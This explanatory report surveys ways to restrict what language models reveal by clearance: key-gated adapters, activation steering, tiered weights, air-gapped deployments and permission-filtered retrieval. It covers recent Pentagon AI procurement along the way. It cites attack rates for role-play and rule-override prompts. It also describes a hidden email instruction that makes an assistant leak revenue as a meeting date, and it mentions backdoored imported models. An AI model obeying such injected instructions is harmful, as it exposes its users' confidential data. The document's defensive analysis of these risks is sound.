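LOCKET, described in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026), moves some of the knowledge back out of the shared weights. It uses a revealing adapter, trained on the original documents, and a defended adapter, trained on a copy in which software has masked names and other personal details. The key is a single special token at the start of the prompt. A small network reads the base model's internal state at that position and selects the adapter. In this kind of language model, the state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so nothing the user types after the key can change the selection.

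The router chose correctly in every test and added less than 4% to response time. In one attack, the researchers removed a name from a European court judgment and asked Qwen3-8B which of 50 candidates belonged there. It picked the right name 52.6% of the time with the key and 7.5% without it, compared with 2% for random guessing. If a key leaks, the operator can replace it and refit the router without retraining either adapter.

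The choice does not obviously need a neural network, since a gateway could look the key up in a table, which would be exact and easier to audit. The defended adapter is a bigger concern. People without a key use a model trained on the restricted documents, if only in masked form, and this breaks non-interference. Without the key, membership inference on a small Llama model still scored 0.63 with masking, compared with 0.50, no better than chance, when differential privacy was used instead. Masking would work even less well for the laboratory, because software can find names and email addresses but is unlikely to recognise the one sentence that gives away a chip design. Sending people without a key to the plain base model would be safer.

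Locket, a 2025 system by He and colleagues, has almost the same name but works in the opposite way. It is designed for commercial services where customers pay to unlock features such as mathematics or database queries. The base model has every feature, and each adapter makes it refuse one. The gateway identifies the customer and attaches an adapter for each feature they have not bought, so there is no password to share.

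To make the refusals harder to bypass, the researchers searched for the small change to the model's internal state most likely to produce a forbidden answer, and trained the model to refuse despite it. Attaching several of these adapters at once made the model refuse everything, with replies that began "Sorry, sorry". They fixed this by limiting the strength of the combined adapters in each layer to that of the strongest single one. The finished system refused all locked requests and lost less than 7% of its performance on unlocked features, and fewer than 5% of attacks on it succeeded.

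A gateway fault is more dangerous with Locket than with separate adapters. If the gateway crashes or fails to attach a file, a user of separate adapters loses access to knowledge they are entitled to, while a Locket user gets access to all the knowledge in the model.

### Permission settings in the activations

Each layer of a model produces a vector of numbers for every token, called its activations or hidden state. Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks on rules in the system prompt succeeded about 28% to 31% of the time, noticed that the same question produces different activations when the prompt gives the user a different role. The activations for each role form a cluster.

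Zhang and colleagues' method uses these clusters without any training. For each department, they average the activations from sample questions to get an anchor point. The system then measures how far each new question's activations are from the anchor for the user's department. It allows questions that are close and refuses those that are distant. For those in between, it pushes the activations towards the user's anchor and away from the others. This cut the success rate of role-play attacks to between 8% and 10%, and made answers 10% to 25% slower. At the 9.3% success rate measured for Llama-3-8B, a user who made five independent attempts would still have about a 39% chance of getting through at least once.

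Some of the same researchers went further in *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small correction for each permission level. They first measured how a permission changes the hidden state. For question $n$ and permission $k$, the shift is

$$\Delta h_{k,n} = h(\text{question } n \text{ with permission rules } k) - h(\text{question } n \text{ alone}).$$

These shifts lay mostly in a few directions. The hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, but 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation between shifts, and 162 accounted for 95%.

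The system therefore learns a matrix $R$ whose rows are a small set of perpendicular directions, and changes the hidden state $h$ only along those:

$$z = Rh, \qquad h' = h + \alpha R^{\top}\bigl(W_k z + b_k - z\bigr).$$

The first equation gives the position of $h$ along the chosen directions. The matrix $W_k$ and the vector $b_k$, which belong to permission $k$, change that position, and $R^{\top}$ maps the change back into the full hidden state. Training adjusts these parts until the model's answers match examples that respect the permission, while the model's own weights stay frozen. These parts add about 0.002% to the model's size. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and a value around 0.5 worked best. With lower values, the model still leaked restricted information, and much higher values damaged permitted answers.

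Sun and colleagues tested this on about 16,000 hospital documents, with four staff roles and four permission levels for each.

| Model | Control | Answers that leaked | Accuracy on permitted content (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 96.8% | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Permit | 0.0% | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 97.0% | 0.773 |
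| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules in the system prompt | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Permit | 2.5% | 0.804 |

When users pretended to be administrators or told the model to ignore its rules, Permit leaked 1.0% of the time on Llama, compared with 14.0% for rules in the prompt. A variant that could weaken each direction but not shift it leaked more in nearly every test.

These results are good, but Sun and colleagues put the medical record into the prompt and measured whether the model withheld parts of it. They did not test whether the correction also holds back facts that the model learned in training, which is what the laboratory needs to know. Permit therefore looks more useful as a second check on a system that fetches documents. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and present Permit as an addition to existing access control.

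*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) scrambles the last hidden state, just before the model turns it into probabilities for the next token. It reorders the numbers, flips some of their signs and reflects the result, and the right key exactly reverses these steps. With separate keys for general, coding and mathematical tasks, the right key unlocked 91% to 96% of prompts and a wrong one at most 10%. The evidence is thin, since the quality tests used only 20 examples each. The extra step also made the models about 40% slower. In live use, if no key is present, the server returns a fixed refusal without running the model. An ordinary check at the gateway would achieve the same, and both depend on nobody tampering with the serving software.

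### A key that rearranges the weights

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, reduce what the model can compute for a given request. They call the result a least-privilege language model, after the security principle that a program should have only the access it needs. As in LoRA, they write a matrix as the product of two thinner ones, but here the product replaces the model's own matrix $W$. The operator then chooses how many terms to use:

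$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_{(:,i)}\,A_{(i,:)}.$$

Each term multiplies one column of $B$ by one row of $A$. A low $g$ gives a weaker model and the maximum restores the full one, so the operator can set $g$ for each user without changing the stored weights. Cutting terms from a finished model would damage it badly, so the researchers train the model at full rank and at one random lower rank in every step.

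A single setting for the whole model could only give each user a weaker or stronger model overall. To weaken it selectively, Rauba and colleagues lowered the rank in particular layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Some combinations reduced its scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, and largely preserved its scores in other subjects. School subjects are much broader than one laboratory's chip plans, and the researchers did not try to suppress particular facts. They also warn that persistent prompting or further training might recover the suppressed abilities.

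Tiered Language Models, designed by El Feghali and colleagues, go furthest in trying to protect a secret from someone who has the weights. The design is meant to let developers publish a model openly while keeping some of its knowledge for authorised users. The key is a secret list of swaps. Each swap exchanges two attention heads (units that relate a token to earlier ones) or two neurons between different layers, which moves weights without changing their values. The swaps involve about 5% of the weights, which the paper calls the tier parameters, $S$. Anyone can run the published model, which is in the public arrangement, and someone with the key can perform the swaps to run the keyed arrangement.

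Rearranging an ordinary model's weights this way degrades its performance. When the researchers randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. So a tiered model has to learn to work in both arrangements from the start.

In the first stage, the model trains on public text in both arrangements. Let $\ell_{\text{pub}}$ and $\ell_K$ be the errors in predicting the next token in the public and keyed arrangements. The tier parameters learn only from the keyed errors, and the remaining weights $\bar{S}$ learn equally from both:

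$$\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L} = \nabla_{\theta_S}\ell_K, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_{\bar S}}\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_{\theta_{\bar S}}\ell_{\text{pub}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_{\theta_{\bar S}}\ell_K.$$

Because the public arrangement has no control over the weights in $S$, it learns to rely on the other weights, which makes it less sensitive to later changes in $S$.

The second stage adds the private data. Training freezes the other 95% of the weights and adjusts only $S$, to minimise

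$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{private}}\bigl[\ell_K\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{public}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{before}} \,\|\, p_{\text{now}}\bigr)\bigr].$$

The first term trains the keyed arrangement on the private data. In the second, $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{now}}$ are the public arrangement's predictions before and during this stage, and KL divergence measures how much they differ. This term penalises changes to those predictions, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.1 in the experiments.

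El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights. They trained the smaller one on 400 invented biographies, each giving a person's age, profession, hobby and salary. It recalled all of them perfectly with the key and none without it. The larger model learned Spanish in one experiment and learned to follow instructions in another, and it again showed these abilities only in the keyed arrangement.

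The keyed arrangement needs to take part in only one training step in 20, which adds about 5% to the computation in the first stage. The public model also needed about 6% more steps to match an ordinary one. Keys are much smaller than adapters because they list positions rather than learned weights. For the 180-million-weight model, the key takes up 5.85 kibibytes, while an adapter with similar performance takes up 3 mebibytes, about 560 times as much. For a model with 100 billion weights, the researchers calculate that the key would take up 266 kibibytes and the adapter 1.9 gibibytes.

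A key that small is easy to distribute, but also easy to leak as an email attachment. It would also be hard to replace, because the model has to learn the key's swaps in the first stage of training. A new key would probably require training a new model, and the old key would still unlock every copy already in circulation.

The researchers tested three attacks by someone who has the weights. When the attacker had only part of the key, recall stayed near zero unless that part was more than 90% of it. Further training on half the biographies revealed nothing about the other half. The sizes of the weights partly revealed which ones belonged to $S$, but not how to rearrange them. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that this proves little, because their models are very small, they tested only three attacks, and they have no cryptographic proof. They expect that an attacker with a lot of computing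 power could try more sophisticated methods.

The design also fits compartments poorly. The researchers extended it to three keys, but each level includes everything below it, as "top secret" includes "secret". Someone with clearance for data recipes and reinforcement learning methods, but not for chip plans, would match none of these levels. Ten separate keys at 5% each would involve half the model's weights, and nobody has tested that. The design also doesn't satisfy non-interference, because the public arrangement still uses the weights in $S$ after they have learned the private data. The KL term keeps the effect small, but swapping the chip plans for recipes in the private data would still change the public model slightly.

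### Locked knowledge is still in the weights

The main objection to nearly all of these designs is that the credential check controls when the model outputs restricted knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights. Everyone therefore uses weights that contain the secrets, whereas a laboratory can keep a separate adapter file away from people who should not have it.

The locks provide some protection when users can only query the model, and the better ones leak much less than rules in a system prompt. But apart from LOCKET's routing, which follows from the structure of the model, the evidence consists of success rates against attacks the researchers thought of. Small leak rates also add up when the users are AI agents. If an agent sent 1,000 requests outside its clearance, a leak rate of 0.27%, the highest for users with the wrong label in *Chain-of-Authorization*, would produce about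 three answers, any of which could contain the whole secret.

The risk is much greater when an attacker has the model's weights. The attacker then controls the software that runs the model and can train it further, so a lock that depends on the form of the prompt or on an extra processing step gives little protection. Most of the papers exclude this case. He and colleagues note that earlier work had reactivated locked features by fine-tuning, and assume that their attackers cannot do so. Shaaban and Elmahallawy, Khan, and Zhang and colleagues make similar assumptions. Only Tiered Language Models are designed to withstand someone with the weights, and the evidence for them comes from models hundreds of times smaller than those a leading laboratory would want to protect.

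Many of an AI laboratory's own staff need access to the model's weights to serve, fine-tune or evaluate it, and most of them have no clearance for chip plans. A credential-gated model would therefore make more sense inside a single compartment, where everyone is cleared for the subject and the credential only controls how much detail each person sees. Between compartments, the laboratory needs a boundary that still holds when someone copies the weights.

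## Separate models on separate networks

The most drastic way to protect a secret in a model is to put the model where only people with clearance can reach it. The laboratory would move its chip plans to a separate network with its own servers and copy of the model, and give accounts only to people who work on chips. A network is air-gapped if no link connects it to the internet or to any less secret network. Governments have kept classified files on air-gapped networks for decades, and since 2024 American agencies have been able to run large language models on them too.

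### The case for a physical boundary

Separate adapters and credential-gated models usually run on servers shared by people with different clearances, so they depend on the gateway to apply the right clearance to every request. A wrong entry in its list of clearances, or a bug in the code that stores recent answers for reuse, could show the chip plans to someone who works on customer contracts. The leak might go unnoticed because the answer would look like any other.

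A gateway failure does much less harm on a separate network. On servers that hold all ten adapters, it can expose ten compartments to the whole laboratory, but on the chip network it can only expose chip plans to people who already have clearance for them.

A physical boundary also satisfies non-interference for everyone outside it, however badly the model behaves. Suppose the laboratory trains a base model with weights $\Phi_0$ on data open to all staff, copies it to the chip network and fine-tunes the copy on the chip plans $D$. The two sets of weights are then

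$$\Phi_{\text{inside}} = \Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi(D), \qquad \Phi_{\text{outside}} = \Phi_0.$$

Replacing the chip plans with recipes changes only the model on the chip network. Users outside that network get the same distribution of answers to every prompt either way, provided that nothing derived from $D$ ever leaves it. The Bell–LaPadula security model has the same rule that information may flow from a less secret level to a more secret one but not back.

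Persistence doesn't help an attacker either. Even a small leak rate adds up over many requests, but an agent with no connection to the model gets no answers, however many requests it sends. An agent that can write and run code might also look for faults in the gateway, but it cannot reach the gateway from outside the network.

An air gap also helps protect the weights from theft, because an attacker can't copy them remotely and needs physical entry or an insider's help. Insiders remain a problem, since a cleared engineer can smuggle out a drive or remember a few lines of an algorithm. Organisations already run that risk with paper files and use background checks and searches to reduce it. When a leak could get a covert source killed, it makes sense to rely on those familiar precautions rather than on new routing software.

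### How an isolated deployment works

Microsoft announced an early example in May 2024. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported that the company had spent 18 months on an isolated service based on OpenAI's GPT-4, including overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. A Microsoft executive said the model was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet.

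In a deployment like this, the developer trains the model outside on unclassified data, and the operator copies the finished weights into the isolated data centre, but never back out. Microsoft's copy of GPT-4 was static, so it could read files but not learn from them. When an analyst adds a report to a prompt, the model uses the text to answer but isn't trained on it. In the notation above, $\Delta\Phi$ stays at zero, and the next analyst gets a model with the same weights. William Chappell, the executive in charge, said this kept the government's model "clean".

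The company that runs the servers often did not develop the model. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its cloud service, and according to Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), prompts, answers and training data stay inside its top-secret cloud, where OpenAI cannot access them. Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks through a similar arrangement. Under a 2024 deal that German describes, the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon Web Services operated the secure software and cloud services that hosted it.

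Users reach the model from inside the government's network. Chappell said about 10,000 people could in theory use the 2024 service. The model's answers also stay on the network, and an analyst who wants to quote one in an unclassified document has to put it through the same release review as any other classified text.

Isolation has drawbacks for both the developer and the customer. A developer that cannot see the prompts cannot watch for misuse, and each new version of the model has to be carried in and approved. Microsoft's service was already live when the company announced it, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. The approval Microsoft announced in January 2025 covered GPT-4o, which the public had been using for eight months.

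### Which models run on which networks

The US military assigns its cloud systems an Impact Level based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Level 7 is for more tightly restricted data. Intelligence agencies approve their top-secret systems under separate rules.

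| Environment | Data it may hold | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Impact Level 5 | Sensitive but unclassified | GenAI.mil, with Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok |
| Impact Level 6 | Up to secret | OpenAI models through Microsoft, authorised in February 2025; agreements with eight companies in May 2026 |
| Impact Level 7 | More tightly restricted | The same eight agreements |
| Microsoft's top-secret cloud | Top secret | Isolated GPT-4 from May 2024; OpenAI models authorised by January 2025 |

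GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot portal, is unclassified, although news reports often discuss it alongside classified systems. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and was meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026. Staff use the portal for paperwork in areas such as planning, policy and logistics.

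Even this milder separation seems to slow work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect to an email inbox. This is one person's impression, but an AI laboratory should take it seriously because agents connected to many tools do part of its research.

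Reports conflict on which model came first on the classified networks. Air Force Times describes Claude as the first AI model approved for classified military networks. A Reuters report carried by teiss in February 2026 named Anthropic as the only AI company whose model was available in classified settings, through third parties. But Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 had gone live in 2024. By April 2025, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025), OpenAI's models were approved at every level, and Palantir was an early adopter on the secret and top-secret clouds. Perhaps the later reports counted only models that the military relied on, since a cloud service can be approved without anyone relying on it. German's more cautious wording, that Claude was "among the only" approved models, is consistent with both accounts.

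Anthropic also announced Claude Gov, a set of model variants for American national security customers, in June 2025. Anthropic says they refuse less often when given classified material and understand intelligence and defence documents better. A developer can train both traits into a model with unclassified or invented examples, so having these traits doesn't mean that a model's weights contain secrets.

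### Replacing Anthropic's models

In early 2026, Anthropic insisted on contract terms that would bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and in late February it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply ChatGPT to classified military systems instead, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

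The replacement took much longer. In March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told Bloomberg Government (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026) that it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use for operations in Iran. In May, the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) published *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which named eight companies whose technology would run on the classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI.

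Under Secretary Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. He said Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence, had switched months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

The move was apparently complete by early October. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The original deadline was the end of August, but Claude was built into several systems and took longer to remove, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the same report. On 11 October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar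 says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the ability to switch models, so his claim about operations deserves some caution.

The courts did not stop the change. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026) reports that a district judge ruled against the designation in August, but that the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and a federal appeals court sided with the government in September.

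Sankar said the models now in use include ones from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's help. This suits an isolated network because the operator can inspect, test and retrain the model without giving an outside company access. Michael said that depending on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

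The episode also shows an advantage of models that read classified files without being trained on them. If Claude learned nothing from the files it processed, its weights contained no secrets to destroy, and the Pentagon lost no knowledge by replacing it because the next model could read the same files. A copy of Claude trained on years of intelligence reports would have been much harder to replace.

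### Reading classified data and training on it

For compartments, whether a model is trained on secrets or only reads them matters more than which company supplies it. In March 2026, The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the Pentagon planned to train copies of commercial AI models on classified data, which models had so far been allowed only to read. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and the AI companies' staff would need security clearance to see any of it. The first trials would use unclassified data to test how well the approach worked.

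The Pentagon's plan would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into model weights and bring AI companies closer to classified data than before, according to the MIT Technology Review text quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Engadget adds that the trained models would be separate versions made specifically for the military. This separation would keep the classified information from the companies' public customers.

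However, training on classified data may not be entirely new. Microsoft's terms for its top-secret cloud, published in January 2025, let customers fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own data. The same cloud offers tools for training open models or building new ones. An intelligence agency could therefore have trained a model on secret files without announcing it. The March report probably applies only to the Pentagon's use of the leading companies' models.

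There is no good public evidence that the Pentagon has gone ahead with its plan to train models on classified data. The May agreements cover deploying models on classified networks, which doesn't require training them there. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that Congress and the public had learned little about how the military uses these tools. Training on classified data is therefore best treated as a plan, though a secret programme would look the same from outside.

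Vincent's September article calls frontier models "military-tuned" and the models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned", but doesn't explain what the tuning consists of. Either term could mean fine-tuned weights, a different system prompt, fewer refusals or just a different set of features. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", but the features it lists are chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, all of which can run on unchanged weights. According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT Mil keeps users' data within its own environment and does not train on it. Since GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work, any tuning there isn't evidence of what the models on classified networks have learned.

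### Commercial access tiers

AI companies also divide their commercial customers into groups, usually without giving each group its own network. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. In June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's trusted access scheme for cyber defence also gives vetted users more help with security work than the public gets.

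Fable's known restriction is a safeguard placed around a capable model. Fable and Mythos belong to the same class, but that doesn't establish whether they have identical weights. If two tiers run on the same weights, a gateway separates them by filtering requests, and a request that gets past the filter reaches the full model. If the restricted tier has its own weights, the company can keep those files on separate servers, and a flaw in the public service won't expose them.

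A company can accept some leakage between tiers that restrict dangerous abilities. Attackers usually need many successful requests to carry out a serious operation, and the company can close their accounts when it notices a pattern. But a single answer can reveal a secret. Compartments are also meant to protect one vetted customer's data from another, which tiers don't need to do.

### Compartments inside the network

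An air gap keeps outsiders off a network but doesn't separate the people on it from each other. Microsoft's service could have had about 10,000 users, and Raymond's Iraq analyst might well have shared it with colleagues who work on Chinese military technology. This was safe as long as the model was static and the software controlled which files each analyst could add to a prompt. If the agency had trained the model on everything any of its analysts was allowed to read, the air gap would not have stopped the Iraq analyst from asking it about China.

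The American networks follow levels of classification, which are much broader than compartments. Secret and top-secret material are stored in different clouds, but a top-secret clearance doesn't entitle anyone to every top-secret file. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German that the problem was "kind of a Catch-22", because a model given enough data to be useful also contains too much sensitive information.

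An organisation could extend the physical boundary by giving each compartment its own network. The imaginary laboratory would then need ten sets of servers, each powerful enough to run a leading model, and would have to install every update ten times. The researcher with clearance for data recipes and reinforcement learning methods would need access to two networks and could not ask either model a question that draws on both subjects. The problem would be worse for the AI research agent, whose job is to combine knowledge from three compartments. If the laboratory connected the networks for the agent, it would again depend on software to keep the compartments apart, which the separate networks were meant to avoid.

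The agent also needs material from outside the network, such as new papers, software packages and test results. Staff can copy these in without breaking the one-way rule, but each transfer takes time and could bring in malicious code. Importing the model's weights carries a similar risk, because a developer or someone who tampered with the files could have trained hidden behaviour into the model before it entered the network. An air gap makes it hard for such a model to send secrets out, but doesn't prevent the model from giving cleared users bad answers.

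Separate networks therefore suit compartments that few people need, that staff rarely have to combine with others, and whose loss would do severe harm. In the laboratory, the best candidate is probably the list of known weaknesses in safeguards. A small team could study it on an isolated system and pass on only the fixes. Chip plans are harder to isolate because the agent needs them to schedule training runs.

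The other compartments could share one isolated research network with a gateway inside it as a second control. An outsider would have to cross the network boundary, and a curious colleague would still have to get past the gateway. The firms that German describes combine the two boundaries by running a commercial model on secure servers and using software to limit which documents it can fetch for each analyst.

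## Keeping secrets out of the weights and fetching them when permitted

An organisation can keep secrets out of a model's weights, as the firms that serve American intelligence agencies do. The model then reads restricted documents only when a permitted user asks a question.

Giving a model documents to read when it answers a question is called retrieval-augmented generation. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it is now the default for companies that want a model to answer questions about their own documents. If it works well enough, many of the adapters and keys become unnecessary, because the access lists on existing files decide what the model reads. When someone leaves a project, an administrator edits a list, and the model's next answer to that person uses none of the project's documents. A thief who copies the weights doesn't get the chip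 plans. The system can also show users which documents an answer came from, whereas knowledge stored in weights is hard to trace to a source, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out.

### From a question to the permitted documents

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts each document into chunks and uses an embedding model to turn each chunk into a vector. It stores the vector with the chunk's text and a copy of the document's label.

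Suppose the researcher with clearance for data recipes and reinforcement learning methods asks why a training run failed. The gateway attaches that clearance to the question. The system turns the question into a vector and searches for the closest chunks among those whose labels the clearance covers. A second model often reranks the results. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) retrieved 20 chunks per question and kept the best four. The system places the selected text in the prompt, and the model uses it to write an answer without any change to its weights.

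The laboratory's memo on training data for reinforcement learning belongs to two compartments, so it would need its own adapter. A retrieval system only needs to check that the user has clearance for both compartments.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three designs for the filter. The system can check labels during the search, keep the most sensitive documents in a separate store, or search everything and discard forbidden chunks afterwards. The last design is the easiest to build but the weakest, because the store has already released the forbidden text, so a single faulty filter can pass it to the model.

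Filters that check exact labels also do better than filters that judge meaning. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which moving the check into the database engine cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is only about two fewer leaks, which is weak evidence on its own. A better reason to trust the database check is that it applies the same rule to every row. In another test from the survey, an AI filter that judged requests by role had an F1 score of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

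Leaving the decision to the model that writes the answer is much worse, because sensitive chunks then enter the prompt and can leak from it. *Contextual Candour* (2026) tested models on text of mixed sensitivity after telling them what to withhold. Qwen-2.5-14B leaked in 46.5% of cases on one dataset. Having the stronger GPT-5.1 filter its answers reduced this to 10.4%, and training Qwen for the task reduced it to 6.3%.

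### Training as a flow of information

Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023) make the formal argument for retrieval in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*. They treat training as moving information from documents into weights, so the weights must carry the restrictions of every document used. Only someone with access to all of those documents may then use the model. If the laboratory trained on all ten compartments, probably nobody would qualify, and giving the model to anyone without full access would amount to declassifying the documents.

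They write $\ell(d)$ for the set of users who may read document $d$. For a group of users $U$, the usable part of the collection $D$ is

$$D_U = \{d \in D : U \subseteq \ell(d)\},$$

the documents that every member of the group may read. Adding a person to the group can only shrink this set. A retrieval system answers a question $x$ with

$$f(x, D, U) = g_\theta(x, D_U),$$

where $g_\theta$ is a model trained on public data. Since $D$ enters the right-hand side only through $D_U$, changing a forbidden document can't change the answer, which is non-interference. The argument holds even if the attacker has the weights $\theta$, because they are public anyway.

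Fine-tuning a separate model for each group also satisfies non-interference. However, this requires many models, and Wutschitz and colleagues object that permissions and documents change constantly and every change requires retraining.

They also compared the quality of the two methods. The task was to complete the abstract of a scientific article given its first tenth, and the article's authors stood in for its authorised readers. On a sample of 50 journal abstracts, perplexity was 10.6 for plain GPT-3, 8.50 for models fine-tuned on documents the authors could read, and 8.42 for retrieval from the same documents. On preprints, the figures were 12.4, 10.6 and 8.45.

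Those documents included the article itself, so retrieval could put text very close to the answer in the prompt. In a harder test on the full sample, retrieval could use only other articles by the same authors. It still reduced perplexity from 10.9 to 9.71 for journal articles and from 12.6 to 10.6 for preprints. Perplexity was slightly worse with documents by a random author than with no documents.

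### Conditions for a correct filter

Jayaraman and colleagues extend their definition of correct access control from adapters to retrieval. The library $C$ consists of collections $C_s$, one for each compartment $s$. For a user with clearance $S_u$, an answer is relevant if the retriever took its context $c$ from the permitted collections:

$$c \in C_{S_u} = \bigcup_{s \in S_u} C_s.$$

Like adapters, this approach relies on a clearance that the user can't edit and a base model that contains no secrets. It also requires each document to be assigned to the correct compartment and the search engine to enforce those assignments.

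Jayaraman and colleagues' definition covers the text that reaches the model but not how the search ranks it. BM25, a common keyword search, gives a word $w$ a weight of roughly $\log(N/n_w)$, where $N$ is the number of chunks in the library and $n_w$ is the number containing the word. If these counts include every compartment, adding 500 chip plans that mention a codename lowers the codename's weight for everyone. The search might then return different permitted documents to a researcher without clearance, which Wutschitz and colleagues' definition doesn't allow. Counting only the chunks the user may read prevents this.

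An auditor can also wrongly conclude that a filter works when the system has failed to find the protected information. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether assistants that remember past conversations would withhold protected facts from unauthorised users. They often did, but only because they had failed to find the facts. In a BM25 system, the right conversation was missing from the top ten results for 76.7% of 73 questions. An auditor should therefore confirm that an authorised user gets the answer, as Jayaraman and colleagues do by comparing two accounts.

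### Leaks through permitted documents

A system can check the right person's permissions and still send a secret to someone else. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, describes an attack on an email assistant. Bob emails Alice asking her to suggest a day for a meeting. He hides an instruction in the email telling the assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and use that number as the day. The assistant finds $7 million in files that Alice is allowed to read and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd and sends the reply, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

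Bhatt and colleagues argue that the system should fetch only documents that everyone in the exchange may read, or else ask Alice for explicit consent. Those documents are Wutschitz and colleagues' $D_U$ when the group includes both Alice and Bob. In the laboratory, the AI research agent should therefore prepare a report for the researcher by searching with only the permissions they share, and leave out the chip plans.

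Users can also work out a secret from documents they are allowed to read. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that models can combine harmless fragments into sensitive conclusions. For example, server orders, a customer's delivery date and a holiday rota might together reveal a release date. Neither document filters nor separate adapters prevent this, because the user is allowed to see every fragment. People could always do this by hand, but a model with a search tool is much faster.

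### Reasons to train anyway

In the AdapterSwap paper, Fleshman and colleagues object that retrieval can use only as much text as fits in the model's context window, the amount it can process at once. Their adapters covered an average of more than 50 million tokens each. They add that the search may miss relevant documents or return distracting ones, that models attend most to the start and end of a long prompt, and that processing retrieved text slows every answer. They accept that combining retrieval with adapters could be useful.

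The adapters trained on the 50 million tokens, but a user can't necessarily retrieve all of that information from them. In the tests, the models continued pages they had trained on, and a model that can do this may still fail to answer a question about the page. Training on many paraphrases of a fact helps a model answer questions about it, according to earlier work summarised in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025).

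Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) raise a different objection in *DOMBA*, which presents a method for training on restricted data, arguing that retrieval alone may not teach a model an organisation's writing style, terminology or specialist knowledge. Bhatt and colleagues likewise regard retrieval as a complement to fine-tuning.

### What the comparisons found

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on events that happened after the models' training ended. They collected Wikipedia text about 2024 events in the United States and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 write more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions that required combining several facts. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

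| Model | Unaided | With retrieval | Trained on the text | Trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

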